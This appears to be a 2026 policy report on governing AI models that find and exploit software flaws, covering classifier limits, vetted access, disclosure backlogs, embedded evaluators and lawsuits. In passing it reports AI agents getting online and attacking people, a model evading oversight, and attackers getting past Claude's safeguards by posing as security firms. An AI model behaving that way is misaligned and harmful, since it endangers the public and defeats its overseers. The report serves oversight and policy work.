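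Even with a 99% success rate, the classifier may fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic can reduce that chance by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, as long as the attacker can't easily open new ones. The 99% figure also covers only the technique Anthropic already knew about.

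Security professionals need less restrictive access, because the filters block much of their legitimate work. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access with less blocking, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Members of Project Glasswing will move to a level called Specialized Access. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for vetted defenders.

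Vetting would have made the 2025 espionage campaign harder, since the attackers simply told Claude that they worked for security companies. It offers less protection if an attacker steals a vetted company's login or sets up a convincing business. It may also exclude freelance researchers and volunteer maintainers who have no employer to vouch for them. Developers could make this less likely by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, and by approving incident responders before an emergency.

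People disagree most about this decision. Those who think a threshold has been crossed would keep exploit-writing models restricted and set a high standard for any wider release. Sceptics think release matters less because they believe the main defences belong in the systems that attackers target. Supporters of wide access would make it easy for vetted defenders to get access and help them pay for it. All three groups can support vetted access if checks are quick and small organizations can pass them. But no access programme can control an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

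### What to do with the flaws a model finds

Developers normally tell a program's maintainers about a flaw before they publish anything. This works badly when a model finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. Maintainers released 532 patches in response to Anthropic's reports between 22 May and 2 November, about three a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of those reports may be duplicates or false alarms, but not enough to make the backlog manageable.

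One response is to send reports only as fast as maintainers can deal with them. But an attacker with a similar model could find an unreported flaw in the meantime. A developer's list of unreported flaws would also be very useful to a thief. By November, Anthropic had found about 33,000 possible flaws that it had not reported, although some were probably false alarms.

A better compromise might be to tell maintainers immediately about any flaw that is easy to exploit and affects many people, and to hold back minor flaws until maintainers have time for them. The developer could also check each report and include a tested patch. That would move work from unpaid maintainers to the company whose model created the backlog of reports. Maintainers would still have to review the patch, because a careless fix can break software or introduce another flaw.

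The money for Project Glasswing mostly pays for model use. Besides the $100 million in credits, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Divided equally among the reported flaws still open in November, the $4 million in donations would be about $900 each. That somewhat understates the support for fixing flaws, because partners can also use their credits to write fixes. But if people are the bottleneck, another $10 million for maintainers would probably protect more users than the same amount in credits.

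All three views support this kind of help. It makes targets harder to attack, which sceptics want, and it lets defenders benefit from the models they already have. For people who think the danger is immediate, it makes better use of the time they hope restrictions will provide.

Developers also learn things about attackers that nobody else can. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks and can compare information across accounts. Publishing what such searches find would help other companies recognize the same attackers. A developer might reasonably delay publishing some details to avoid warning the attacker or exposing a victim.

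OpenAI also has a policy on disclosing its models' misbehaviour. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Staff can therefore raise a case that managers would prefer to keep quiet, but an internal group still makes the decision.

### Who checks the developer

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

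This is much better access than the three outside investigators had after the Hugging Face incident, when they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. People who work inside a company for months can see whether staff follow the safety rules on an ordinary day. But these evaluators are there at the company's invitation and lack the legal powers of bank examiners, who work for a regulator. They cannot order a developer to stop a run, and the company can end the arrangement.

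AISI's access to models can easily change. Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since AISI's own July test had gone badly wrong. Even so, leaving AISI out meant one fewer government test of a model whose predecessor had attacked real people.

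Sceptics have particular reason to want outside scrutiny, because they suspect companies of exaggerating what their models can do. People who fear the models want it in case companies understate the danger. Supporters of wide access could use the findings to show which models are safe enough to share. All three groups should want evaluators to publish results that embarrass a company, whether they show that it exaggerated its models' capabilities or understated their danger.

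In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would not generally release new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

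Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. LeCun had made much the same accusation earlier. The complaint is somewhat persuasive about compulsory tests and paperwork, which a large company can afford more easily than a small rival. It is less persuasive about the waiting period, which would slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. They might still welcome the wait if it kept them from losing ground to each other.

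Legislators can address part of this problem without settling what motivates Amodei. They could apply the most expensive duties only to companies above a certain size and let an independent body set the tests. Supporters of wide access would also want the law to allow open-weight models below a clearly defined capability threshold.

OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and it supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. It has also proposed that developers agree to pass shared safety checks before going beyond each of a series of capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI didn't specify the threshold or what would count as passing.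 Competitors could therefore all endorse the idea without agreeing to anything that would stop them from building more capable models.

### What the law requires

| Binding duties | Voluntary commitments | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk (California, large developers) | Pause training while fixing safety problems | Let the government block risky training |
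| Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU, the most capable general-purpose models) | Restrict access to a model or vet its users | Require outside tests and embedded evaluators |
| Report certain serious safety incidents (California and the EU) | Give outside evaluators access | Wait before using a much stronger model to build the next |
| Avoid unfair or deceptive business practices | Fund repairs and publish reports on misuse | Agree shared safety checks at capability limits |

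California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These limits spare small companies, but they could also miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the computing threshold.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI gives them one way to show they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Fortune points out that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary commitment, even though the Act requires frontier developers to have a policy of that kind.

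It is less clear how far these laws apply to testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both, covers released models. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so the provision on internal use may matter more than the rest of the document.

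The California Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community. The Attorney General argues in the complaint that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and exposed anyone with an internet connection to danger. Boone reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices at issue. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

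A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents, but that does not show OpenAI took reasonable care. The harder question for the nuisance claim may be whether the danger continues. OpenAI has added monitoring and a stop switch, but the state can point to the agent that got online in September, after the first round of improvements.

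Other officials are seeking information but have not yet sued. In August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI be more open about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which legally requires a response.

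The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need a new AI law. The subpoenas seek information and do not establish that either company did anything wrong.

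Cases like these can give voluntary commitments some legal force. A company does not have to promise to monitor every test, but if it breaks such a promise, a state may argue that it deceived the public. This kind of enforcement should appeal to people who hold any of the three views, because it punishes carelessness without restricting defenders or requiring agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

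It also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. OpenAI's 30-minute limit and 35-second stop are useful partly because outsiders can tell whether the company kept to them, but a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to promise only a "prompt" response. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring every large developer to publish specific limits.
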